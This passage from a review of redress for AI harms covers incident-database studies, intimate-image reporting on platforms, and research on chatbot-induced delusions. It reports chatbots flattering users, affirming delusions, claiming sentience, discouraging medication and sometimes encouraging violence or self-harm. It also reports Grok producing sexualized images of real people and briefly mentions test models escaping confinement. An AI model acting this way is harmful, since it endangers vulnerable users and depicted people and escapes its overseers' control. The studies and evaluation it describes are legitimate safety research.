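Harmed people protest and sue, but they almost never appear in the columns for compensation, design or policy. Xiao and colleagues conclude that they have little influence over outcomes. The zeros exaggerate how little influence they have, partly because of how the columns are defined. Companies pay compensation and legislatures pass laws, so a person who sues for money and wins appears only under lawsuits, and one who persuades a legislator may not appear at all. The researchers also observed that almost none of the incidents showed any sign that anyone had consulted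 the people affected. This supports their conclusion better, though journalists might not mention a consultation that did take place.

Harmed people brought more lawsuits than regulators and advocacy groups did, according to the paper's counts, although its discussion says the reverse. Harmed users brought 84 and harmed non-users brought 27, compared with 44 by advocacy groups and 23 by regulators. These counts are approximate because the model scored only 67 percent on identifying who had sued.

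Access to the courts seems to depend heavily on the type of harm. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions about AI with incidents in AIID. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up 14.9 percent of the incidents, but similar topics made up only 4.7 percent of the opinions. Intellectual property made up 28.8 percent of the opinions, but the closest incident category made up only 0.2 percent of the incidents. The categories do not match exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an author whose book was copied by a company is much more likely to get a ruling than a job applicant rejected by an algorithm.

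Pi and colleagues looked more closely at 43 disputes in which people had made specific demands of a company or public body. Their case table lists affected people among the challengers in more than half of the disputes. For six of those, it also lists compensation or restoration of what people had lost, although the summary of one, a wage claim against McDonald's, describes the claim as unfinished.

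Disputes ended quickly when the harm was obvious, its source was clear and the organization had an easy alternative, as with the A-level grades. Others lasted years. In 2012, people in Idaho challenged the formula that set their budgets under Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The state called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that they had no fair way to contest cuts they could not examine, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required a new system. In March 2025 a court held the state in contempt over its delays, and the work was still incomplete in 2026.

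An organization may also refuse to believe the person who reports a harm. In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association replaced its human helpline with a chatbot called Tessa, which gave users weight-loss tips. When one user complained, a vice president of the association accused her of making it up. The association acknowledged the problem and suspended the chatbot only after evidence confirmed her account and public criticism grew.

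### Who answers for the harm

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, asked whether a company is more likely to respond when everyone knows it was responsible. They studied the 962 incidents in AIID as of March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors had been tagging articles that contained a response from the system's developer or deployer. The researchers read all 163 tagged articles, which covered 48 incidents. Only five were official acknowledgments of the kind the editors wanted. The others quoted spokespeople whom journalists had contacted, or described what victims, parents and lawmakers had done.

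The result from Richards and colleagues seems to contradict the finding by Xiao and colleagues that the responsible party made a statement in 51 percent of incidents. The two differ mainly because Richards and colleagues counted only direct acknowledgments that companies volunteered, while Xiao and colleagues counted any public comment, including a denial. The tagging was also recent and patchy.

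Richards and colleagues conclude that knowing the culprit does not bring more accountability. A single organization had both developed and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of those with a response. But when the culprit is unknown, the tagged articles cannot include its reply. They mostly describe public anger about deepfakes, which made up 80 percent of the incidents with no known developer or deployer. The figures therefore show that people organize when there is nobody to hold responsible, but they are much weaker evidence of how identifiable companies behave.

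Companies may also take harm to an organization more seriously than harm to users. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages, the company published a blog post about what it had learned, but when a different Microsoft system harmed an organization, it opened an inquiry within a month. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and two cases are too few for a much stronger conclusion.

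### Three kinds of justice at one school

Xiao and colleagues draw on three traditions of justice, which set different standards for whether a response to harm is good enough. Punitive justice requires consequences for the wrongdoer in proportion to the harm. Restorative justice starts with the harmed person's needs and works through acknowledgment, apology, dialogue and support. Transformative justice aims to change the conditions that made the harm possible.

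Richards and colleagues studied one case in detail. In October 2023, Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that fake nude images of its female students had circulated among students over the summer. One victim, a 14-year-old, said there were more than 30.

Punitive justice would have required identifying and punishing whoever made and shared the images. Students and staff reported seeing the images in private group chats, but the police had not recovered any, which made their source hard to trace.

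Restorative justice would have required someone to ask each girl what she wanted. One might have wanted proof that the copies were gone, and another to avoid sharing a classroom with the person responsible. According to Pi and colleagues, school officials instead suggested that the images had been deleted and were no longer circulating. The first recorded reaction was a letter from one parent urging the others to join in demanding a better response. Punishment could also have made repair harder, since a student facing criminal charges has good reason not to admit anything or apologize.

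This case went furthest toward transformative justice. The 14-year-old started a charity for victims of AI misuse, and she and her mother lobbied lawmakers in Washington. New Jersey made deceptive deepfakes a crime in April 2025, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act, a federal law on intimate images, that spring. She and her mother helped to change the law, although the zeros in the table of actors suggest that harmed people never do. But a new criminal law cannot be applied to acts committed in 2023, and Pi and colleagues list no compensation or other individual redress for the girls at Westfield.

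## Reporting intimate images to online platforms

People who find an intimate image of themselves online often report it first to the company that runs the website or app, because the company can take it down, sometimes within hours, which a new criminal law does not do. Researchers call such pictures non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a term that covers both real and AI-generated images made or shared without the depicted person's consent.

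*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 adults in the United States who had reported NCII of themselves. Five had been under 18 when it happened. The participants' main cases dated from 2011 to 2024, and those described in detail mostly involved real photographs. Someone reporting an AI-generated image goes through the same steps, though AI makes some of them harder. The study leaves out people who gave up before they began a report, so it may understate how hard it is to start.

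### One report, step by step

The depicted person has to learn that the image exists and then find it. One participant's nude photos had leaked in a breach of Snapchat and ended up, with identifying details, on websites that specialize in NCII. The participant no longer had copies, so they had to find the pictures again, take screenshots and send them to Google. They worried that hackers might steal the pictures from Google too. Others searched through dozens of pages of other people's images to find their own. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), a Harvard review of seven platforms, identifies two more risks. Searching for an image can push it up in search results and recommendations, and an abusive partner who has put spyware on the person's phone may see the searches.

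Keeping evidence can conflict with staying safe. A girl whose abuser threatened to share her nude photos blocked and unblocked him several times on Reddit, and the site then would not let her report him. On Discord, a chat service, she deleted his messages because they were hard to look at, and so lost the evidence she needed to report him. Another participant needed almost seven weeks, a lawyer and lawsuits in more than one state to find out from Instagram who was sending pictures of her to people she knew.

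Intimate images made with AI contain less evidence of who made them. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compares imagined cases with and without AI. In a secretly filmed sex video, the apartment, a tattoo or the file's metadata may identify the former partner who made it. A fake based on a public photo contains no such clues, and anyone with internet access could have made it. If the police already have a suspect, they may find new traces on the suspect's phone, such as a nudification app and the original photo. The scenarios are plausible, but they do not show how often investigations fail for lack of clues in the image. In the Spanish mother's complaint to the AEPD, nothing in the picture identified the boy, and the agency found him through his phone number.

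The next step is to choose a category for the report. Someone stole one participant's erotic photos, set up a fake Instagram account in their name, and built a website to solicit sex from their followers. This was impersonation, harassment and a sexual content violation at once, but the form allowed only one choice. The participant searched online to find out which was most likely to work. In another case, photos of a woman in leggings were harmless until an impostor posted them to people in her Muslim community. A category such as "nudity" does not describe that harm.

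Many forms have had no suitable category. In research published in 2023, a team in northern Italy tried to report NCII on 45 platforms (25 general services and 20 for adult content). They could not file a report on about 36 percent of the platforms, and they could say precisely what was wrong on only 16 percent. The team then built a mock blog and asked 39 people to imagine finding an intimate photo of themselves there under the title "This is my ex". Each person reported six blurred images, using each of three kinds of form twice. The table shows how many of the reports would have let a moderator understand what had happened.

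| What the report mentioned | Menu with the right option | Menu without the right option | Text box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both an intimate image and the lack of consent | 11 | 0 | 22 |
| One of the two | 43 | 40 | 38 |
| Neither | 23 | 36 | 17 |

Even when the right option existed, people chose it in only 11 of 77 reports. It was listed under "something else" in a menu with 47 second-level items. The text box produced the clearest reports but took the longest, and people liked it least because they were embarrassed to describe the picture to a stranger. The participants were mostly young, educated volunteers imagining the situation, and a real victim in distress might do worse. The results support using a short menu that names non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) at the top, with an optional text box.

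Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. Reddit listed "Non-consensual intimate media" among its main categories. Facebook and Instagram put non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) under headings such as bullying or adult content, and TikTok put it under violence or sexual content. Snapchat's main option was about someone leaking "my nudes", which does not fit someone who never took any. X's policy dated from 2021 and referred to pictures taken, or apparently taken, without consent, but not to pictures created without consent.

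A reported image often stays up while the person who reported it waits for a decision. One woman's photo stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, and by then other sites had copied it. She thought a platform should take a reported image down at once and review it afterwards. In the Harvard review, TikTok and X said they would hide a reported post from the person who reported it, but other users could still see it. The other five platforms did not explain what would happen to the post during the review. None of the seven gave a clear deadline or a way to ask questions. Simple updates help. The participant with the leaked Snapchat photos appreciated emails that confirmed each submission and listed the pages that were still up, because they knew what to report again.

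A platform may also reject the report. Instagram told one woman that accounts using her nude photos as profile pictures and sending her slurs did not break its rules. Participants usually received an automated message, with no way to appeal. After the girl on Discord reported a man who had offered her money for sexual images, the moderators banned her for "teen self-endangerment", which locked her out for several days. This secondary harm made her later report to Reddit weaker as evidence, because she left out parts of what had happened for fear of another ban.

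Even a successful removal may not last. The participant with the leaked Snapchat photos filled in Google's form four to six times, every two or three days, because the websites kept uploading the pictures again. Another woman had to learn a new procedure for each site that showed her images. StopNCII.org, a service run by a British charity, reduces this work. It converts a picture into a code, called a hash, on the victim's device. Participating companies can then use the hash to find and block copies, and the picture never leaves the device. But StopNCII.org cannot find images that the victim has not seen. A screenshot or an AI-altered version may also need its own hash, which is a serious weakness when an app can turn one ordinary photo into many different fakes.

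Two of the 13 participants were still filing reports when the researchers interviewed them. For three others, it had been over within a day.

### Institutional betrayal

Li and colleagues explain these experiences using the theory of "institutional betrayal", which psychologists have applied to schools, churches, workplaces and the military. Institutional betrayal occurs when a person turns to an institution they trust or depend on after a traumatic event, and the institution's response, or lack of one, makes the trauma worse. For example, a university might ignore a student's report of rape.

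Psychologists measure institutional betrayal with a 12-item questionnaire. Its items include whether the institution made the experience difficult to report, responded inadequately, denied what had happened or punished the person for reporting it. The researchers used these items to label passages in interviews with the 13 participants, who did not fill in the questionnaire themselves. Two researchers first labeled three interviews and resolved their disagreements, then the team reviewed all the interviews in the same way. They found nearly every item in the participants' accounts, especially difficult reporting and inadequate responses.

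The theory is useful because it separates harm done by the perpetrator from harm done by the company's process. A company cannot undo what the perpetrator did, but it can fix a form that stops people from reporting someone they have blocked.

Betrayal is a narrower idea than secondary harm, since it requires trust or dependence. The participants had used these platforms for friendship, work and art, and several had expected a large company to act quickly. A schoolgirl shown in a fake nude may never have used the site where it appears, and so may have had no reason to trust the company that runs it. She still depends on that company because nobody else can remove the picture as fast.

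A researcher who labels interviews using a list of betrayals is likely to find some, and recruiting partly through an advocacy group may have brought in people with harder cases. Thirteen interviews can show that particular failures happen, but not how common they are. A company could check many of the details, such as how Reddit treats blocked accounts.

Participants who suggested improvements wanted help from trained people and honest updates, even when the answer was no. *Designing a Trauma-Informed Safety by Design Framework*, a proposal for NCII removal services, argues that most existing systems deal with the logistics of removal but neglect the effects of trauma. The people who would use a new design should judge whether it is less distressing. Falduti and Radu (2025), in *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation*, built a chatbot that asks short questions and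 drafts a report for both the platform and the police. Two lawyers and a police officer rated it highly, but no victims took part in the pilot.

### Copyright notices and NCII reports on X

For years, copyright was the best legal tool for removing an intimate image in the United States. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act requires platforms to remove copied material promptly after a valid notice. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a copyright notice worked better on X than a report under the platform's own rules against non-consensual nudity.

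The researchers generated nude images of five women who did not exist, and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five images from each of ten new accounts, making 50 posts. Posing as the women, they reported 25 posts for copyright infringement and 25 for non-consensual nudity.

X removed all 25 posts in the copyright group within 25 hours (about 20 hours on average) and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. In three weeks, it removed none of the 25 posts in the other group and did not penalize or notify the accounts that had posted them.

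Copyright is still a poor tool for many victims. It normally belongs to whoever took the photo, so it can help someone whose own selfie has leaked but not someone photographed by an abusive partner. X also sent the full copyright notice, which had to include a name and street address, to the account that had posted the image, so a real victim would have revealed both to the person abusing her.

According to Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, Qiwei Li, who led the test, concludes that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own stated policies. That is the most likely explanation, but the two kinds of report also differed in other ways. A copyright notice includes a signed legal statement and a link to the original picture, which a moderator can check. X allows consensual nudity, and nobody can tell from a picture alone whether the person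 in it agreed to its publication. The test also covered only one platform, and the posts received about eight views each. X might have acted sooner on a picture that was spreading.

The OECD's incident monitor lists the test itself as an AI incident. The entry, *X (Twitter) Fails to Remove AI-Generated Deepfake Nudes Reported as Nonconsensual Content* (2024), treats the harm as having occurred, although the depicted women did not exist.

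These results describe X in 2024. US law has since changed, and X's form now includes an option for reports under the new law. Repeating the test with that option would help show how much difference the law has made.

### Grok's images on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into X. Users can tag it in public conversations, where everyone can see its replies. After X added image editing in December 2025, Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images of adults and children within days, according to a Center for Countering Digital Hate estimate that Harlan and colleagues cite.

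The problem continued for months. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of them, of which the researchers could analyze 50,041. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok complied. Combining the model's results with human checks, the researchers estimated the true number at about 1,500, or 3 percent of the conversations with images.

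Most users asked for edits to an existing picture. About 60 percent of the conversations included a request to make the person's appearance more revealing, 54 percent a request for a sexualized outfit, and 42 percent a request to remove clothing or increase nudity. In 86 percent of the conversations, the target was a single person. About 81 percent of the targets appeared to be women or girls. Private individuals made up 23 percent of the targets, and celebrities 24 percent. The sample excludes images people made in private chats, and some pictures had disappeared before the researchers could retrieve them, so the true scale was larger.

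A depicted person could complain through X's form for sensitive content, and X had at least one reporting route that did not require an account. But the complaint went to the company whose own feature had produced the image. Of the seven platforms in the Harvard review, only X did not refer people to outside support. X promises to permanently suspend the original poster of non-consensual intimate media, but Grok posts the picture in its own reply to a user's request, so it is unclear whom X would suspend. Because the request is public, the victim may be able to see which account made it, whereas someone who uses a private nudification app leaves no such public record.

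In early 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it deployed Grok. The investigation was still under way when Harlan and colleagues completed their review in the spring. It concerns how X handles risk across the whole service and could lead to better safeguards, but a woman who wants a picture removed still has to report it.

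Three women also filed a class action against xAI in California in March 2026. They argue that xAI's own systems created and processed the images of them, so the company did more than host what users uploaded. This matters because Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for content that users post.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish NCII, including AI-generated images. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to remove NCII within 48 hours of a valid request from the depicted person or someone acting for them. Platforms must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies and must explain their process in plain language. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties, and each violation can cost a company $53,088.

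The rule gives victims the deadline that most of the 13 participants never had, and victims do not need to own the copyright to use it. However, the Act punishes publishing an image but not creating one that nobody shares. It applies mainly to services that host users' content, so the duties of a company that only sells a nudification tool are unclear. A victim may also have to report a slightly altered fake separately because it is not an identical copy.

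There is little evidence on how well the rule works, partly because the Act does not require platforms to publish figures on NCII. Most platforms in the Harvard review combine NCII with other sexual content in their public reports. Reddit and X report it separately, but their latest figures in the review predate the rule. Reddit received 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and took action on 49.7 percent of them. X received 76,392 reports in the second half of 2024. If Reddit's next figures show action on a much larger share, that could mean the rule is working or that Reddit is removing more lawful pictures, and telling which would require knowing how many of the reports were valid.

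The visible changes so far are in the reporting process. Reddit and X now name the Act in their forms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has said it will share hashes of the NCII it removes with StopNCII.org so that other platforms can block the same images. The FTC has told platforms to consider sharing hashes, but this remains voluntary.

The law seems less likely to stop people from making the images. Cuevas and Ribeiro studied three forums where people create sexual deepfakes and found that new US regulation did not suppress the activity, according to Fontana and colleagues. Victims also have to keep finding the pictures, reporting them and watching for new copies. Qiwei Li told Hindi that the Act may fix the platform failure her test documented, but that it does not remove this burden.

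### False notices and lawful speech

The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the US helpline for victims of NCII, warns that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints. The Act also protects platforms from claims over material they remove in good faith. A platform therefore risks a penalty if it leaves up NCII but risks very little if it removes a lawful image. Someone could exploit this to silence an adult performer, or to remove a news photograph or political satire.

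The test on X supports the worry, although it had a different purpose. Under legal pressure, X quickly removed the images and suspended the accounts in response to all 25 copyright notices, even though the complainants were invented women with randomly generated addresses.

Platforms can also overreact to a law. After Congress passed a package of laws on online sex trafficking in 2018, Tumblr removed all nudity. This took down the pictures that one of the 13 participants had been trying to remove for years, but also pictures that other people, including sex workers, had chosen to share. The same participant described sexting with a partner again as the sign that she had healed, so a ban on all intimate images would not have been a victory for her.

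Harlan and colleagues answer that platforms should remove first and verify later, because leaving real NCII online does far more harm than briefly hiding a lawful picture. This argument is convincing for most intimate pictures, because nobody can take back a copy that has spread, but less so for a news photograph that matters only on the day it appears. It also depends on a working appeals process, which the Act does not require.

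According to Meta's figures, users appealed 894,000 of its decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity in the last three months of 2025, and Meta restored about 750,000 of the posts, or 84 percent. This is not the error rate for NCII, because the figures cover all kinds of nudity and people who know that their post was allowed are more likely to appeal. But the figures show that a company can make many mistakes in this area and correct them when users are able to appeal.

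A participant who had used copyright notices proposed another safeguard. The depicted person would sign a statement that they are in the picture and did not consent to its publication, and the poster would have a chance to respond. Requiring a signature would discourage casual misuse of the process, but the copyright notices on X were signed too, so a signature does little unless someone can check it. The platform could verify the complainant's identity without revealing it to the poster, which would avoid the worst feature of the copyright process.

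Ideally, platforms would hide an intimate image from everyone as soon as the person depicted reports it, then give both that person and the uploader a quick decision and an appeal to a human reviewer. Platforms should also publish the share of reports they reject as unfounded, as Harlan and colleagues recommend, because that would show how common false reports are.

### Australia's eSafety Commissioner

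Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, a person depicted in an intimate image, or someone acting for them, can complain to the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator for online safety. The Commissioner can investigate and order the person who posted the image, the platform or the website's hosting company to remove it, normally within 24 hours. The law also covers altered images, including fake nudes.

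This meets several of the needs the 13 participants described. If a platform ignores or rejects a report, the victim can ask someone else to decide, and an official can pursue the website on the victim's behalf. An outside investigator has no financial interest in keeping the picture up or avoiding a fine, and can examine a doubtful claim before ordering removal. Li and colleagues note that victims in the United States have called for a similar national office.

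Such an office could not replace reporting to platforms. Reddit alone received an average of about 760 reports of non-consensual intimate media a day in the first half of 2025, and a public agency would need a very large staff to investigate each one. Websites set up to distribute such media may also ignore orders from another country. An official investigator is most useful when a platform has refused to act, when the two sides disagree about consent, or when the same images keep reappearing.

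## Chatbot users who reported delusions and self-harm

Someone who finds a fake nude of themselves can report the picture to a company that can remove it, but a person who believes, with a chatbot's encouragement, that assassins are hunting them has no reason to report the chatbot while the belief lasts. The public has learned about this kind of harm mostly from relatives, from people who recovered, and from the transcripts they kept.

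### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Some of these people complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and journalists made the complaints public by filing freedom of information requests. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the agency received over about a year. Some were about problems such as subscriptions that were hard to cancel or bad advice on feeding a puppy, but others described a mental health crisis.

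In March 2025, a mother in Utah reported that her son was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was telling him not to take his prescribed medication and that his parents were dangerous. She wanted someone to make it stop but could not find a phone number for OpenAI. The next month, a user in Virginia described weeks in which the chatbot had presented stories about murder investigations and assassination threats as real. The user had been awake in fear for more than 24 hours, and asked for an investigation of the chat logs, contact with a human at OpenAI, a written acknowledgment of the harm, and compensation.

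The FTC does not handle individual cases like this. Complaints go into Consumer Sentinel, a database for law enforcement. A spokesperson said in FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* that the agency does not respond to each one but uses them to choose what to investigate and to warn consumers about fraud. FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints against several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through a records request. The spokesperson did not say whether the FTC was using the complaints to investigate any particular AI service.

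The Utah mother's complaint could therefore serve as a warning, but it was unlikely to help her son, and it reached few people at first. She filed the complaint two months before Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, began the conversations with ChatGPT that he later described in the New York Times.

The FTC removed names before releasing the complaints, and neither outlet could verify them. Several also rely on ChatGPT's statements about itself, which are weak evidence. One user wrote that ChatGPT had said its programming put the brand before customers' well-being, and another that it had admitted to being dangerous. A chatbot that readily agrees with a delusion will probably agree with an accusation too, so these statements show little about how OpenAI designed it. One complaint, from Washington State, is presented as testimony "from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT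 helped to write it, so an investigator would need the original conversation.

The complaints do not all support the same remedy. One person told the FTC that their psychiatrist had seen them improve with the help of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users and involved in many of the reported delusions. When OpenAI abruptly removed it, the person shook uncontrollably, could eat only soup, and needed a change of medication. Withdrawing a model can protect some users and hurt others, which is a good reason to give notice.

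In September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks from their products. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) describes the inquiry alongside recent security failures, such as the OpenAI test models that escaped their confinement and compromised part of the AI platform Hugging Face. The article does not mention the complaints about delusions. In October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, it sought documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. "Safety incidents" could include mental health crises, but the FTC declined to comment further.

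### The Human Line Project

Affected people also began to collect reports themselves. A relative of Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Canada, became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was hospitalized involuntarily for three weeks. Brisson found little help, so he searched Reddit for similar stories and invited people to describe theirs in an online form. In the first week he wrote to about 25 people, and about ten replied, reporting six deaths or hospitalizations in total, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

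Brooks helped found the group. In May 2025 he had asked ChatGPT a question about pi, and the conversation grew into what the chatbot called a new framework for understanding the world. When he objected that he had not finished high school, the chatbot replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption, and he contacted authorities in the United States and Canada to warn them. Nobody answered, and he began to doubt the claims. He then asked Google's Gemini chatbot about them, and it eventually told him they were impossible. Learning this left him ashamed and with suicidal thoughts.

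James, a man in upstate New York who goes by his middle name, had spent $900 on a computer to rescue ChatGPT from its makers. He was still trying when he read Brooks's story in the Times. A few paragraphs in, he recognized his own experience in another affected person's account. He now moderates the support group with Brooks.

Dupré quotes Brisson in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* as saying that people had submitted 350 cases to the project by March 2026. The support group had about 200 members that August. Neither number is a count of diagnoses. Brisson's form collects people's own accounts, and neither article describes a medical check on the people who submit them or any screening of the group's members.

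The group now focuses on peer support through Discord text channels and weekly audio calls. Moderators tell members that the group does not replace professional therapy. Its members include both recovering users and relatives of people who are still absorbed in a chatbot, and the two can upset each other. Dex, a moderator, saw his marriage end after his wife said she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He finds it hardest when people who have only just stopped still speak reverently of their chatbot. James thinks this friction helps people recover, because a chatbot does not provide it.

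An investigator would face the same division. A wife who believes she is talking to spirits and a husband who believes a chatbot is misleading her are both affected people, and they will give opposite accounts. Even if the husband is correct about the chatbot, that doesn't entitle him to hand over her private conversations.

The project's moderators put researchers and journalists in touch with members who want to talk to them. Some members agreed to share their chat logs with a research team led from Stanford University. The project removed identifying details from the logs before the researchers saw them, and it did not share information about age or gender.

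### The chat logs of 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reportedly suffered psychological harm. In a "delusional spiral", a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other over time.

Besides the Human Line members, the researchers recruited people through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Every question was optional, and only four of the 19 participants gave any information about themselves. Family members could also submit logs. One of the 19 users had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories, and the journalists' reporting supported the events described in the logs. The researchers left out logs in other languages, files they could not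 process and logs with no sign of delusion. Their group, SPIRALS, still invites people to describe harmful experiences with chatbots and lets them decide whether to include transcripts.

The team read the logs and listed recurring behaviors, which they call codes. They started with 53 codes and ended with 28. Eighteen cover the chatbot's behavior, such as claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm, and ten cover the user's, such as expressing suicidal thoughts. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fit, from 0 to 10. Most codes counted as present if they scored at least seven, but codes about harm had to score at least nine.

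To check the model's work, the researchers labeled 560 messages themselves without seeing its answers. Agreement among the human labelers was 0.613 (Fleiss' kappa), and the model's agreement with the human majority was 0.566 (Cohen's kappa), where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was far below average for some codes. For example, the model's agreement with people was only 0.08 on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

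For the most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent ones. Their review removed false alarms but could not find messages the model had missed.

More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered users or affirmed what users said. In 37.5 percent, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance. In 21.2 percent, it wrote as if it were sentient. Every user in the study treated the chatbot as a conscious being at some point. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within three messages.

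Conversations also tended to last more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. The researchers suggest that such messages may keep people talking. But people already attached to a chatbot are likely both to write romantic messages and to stay longer, and the logs are not enough to separate these two explanations.

The next table shows how often the chatbots responded in each way after a user expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. One user could receive several of these responses.

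| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or assisted it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The paper also gives a figure of 17 percent for encouraging violence. This may be an error, since it matches the rate for discouraging violence, and the researchers' summary uses 33.3 percent. In one log, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

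A news story about such a case quotes a few alarming lines. A full log also contains the ordinary messages around them, in order, so a researcher can check who first raised an idea, how often the user expressed doubt, and what the chatbot replied each time. Brooks remembers objecting that he had not finished high school, and a researcher could use a log to check how often he raised objections like that.

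Chat logs leave out most of what happened away from the screen. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* and heard about lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role-play or grand theories. Some tried to patent their ideas or contacted outsiders about them.

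The researchers selected the 19 logs for signs of delusion, so the logs can't be used to estimate how common delusional spirals are. The study also had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots for just as long and stayed well. If those people also receive flattery in 70 percent of messages, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 came to harm. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes describe what happened to their participants and cannot be used to distinguish delusional conversations from others. Readers can also learn little from the sample about differences between products, because 81 percent of the chats were with GPT-4o.

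### DelusionEval

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) later used the logs to test other models. It took 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 users. For each user message, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes one reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judges whether the reply shows a particular behavior, one of 16 based on the earlier codes. The test then discards the reply and returns to the real transcript for the next message, so every model responds to the same user messages.

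The table gives the percentage of replies with each type of behavior. "Delusional" covers behavior such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, and "relationship" covers expressions of romance or friendship.

| | Delusional | Relationship | Assisting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 86% | 67% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70% | 53% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50% | 36% | 7% |
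| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 11% | under 1% |

The original replies look so bad partly because the researchers chose stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but it did much better when it answered the same messages again. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original transcripts would therefore exaggerate how much OpenAI's models have improved. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the second run of GPT-4o is fairer and still shows a large improvement, with delusional replies falling from 50 to 16 percent.

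Elsewhere, newer and larger models were not reliably better, and neither were models that reason before they answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave relationship replies 27 percent of the time, twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. One Qwen model often justified harmful replies in its reasoning by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play.

Longer conversations made several chatbot behaviors worse, which a safety test consisting of a single question would not detect. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

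Privacy limits how far other people can use the finding. Software replaced names and other identifiers in the short stretches of conversation, and eight researchers then checked the results by hand. The longer conversations are the most useful for testing but also the easiest to trace to a real person. The team could not reliably remove identifiers from them, so it keeps them private.

The test has other weaknesses. It leaves out the memory features that let a chatbot draw on earlier conversations, and it draws unevenly on participants, with 99 stretches of conversation from one and three from another. It also cannot show how a user would have reacted to a better reply. The researchers warn that a good score does not make a model clinically safe. Still, developers can test each new model on the same conversations, so the 18 people's reports can serve as a warning long after the product they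 used is gone, although the test offers those people no redress.

### Illness, heavy use and the chatbot's replies

Someone who becomes delusional while using a chatbot may already have been ill, or close to it. Long hours online, with little sleep or human contact, may have made them ill regardless of what the chatbot wrote. Or the chatbot's replies may have turned an odd idea into a fixed belief. All of these can be true of the same person. The Utah mother's son had prescribed medication, which suggests an earlier illness, but advice to stop taking it could have made that illness worse.

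*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then for personal advice. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from US tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Doctors found no physical illness or drug use. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

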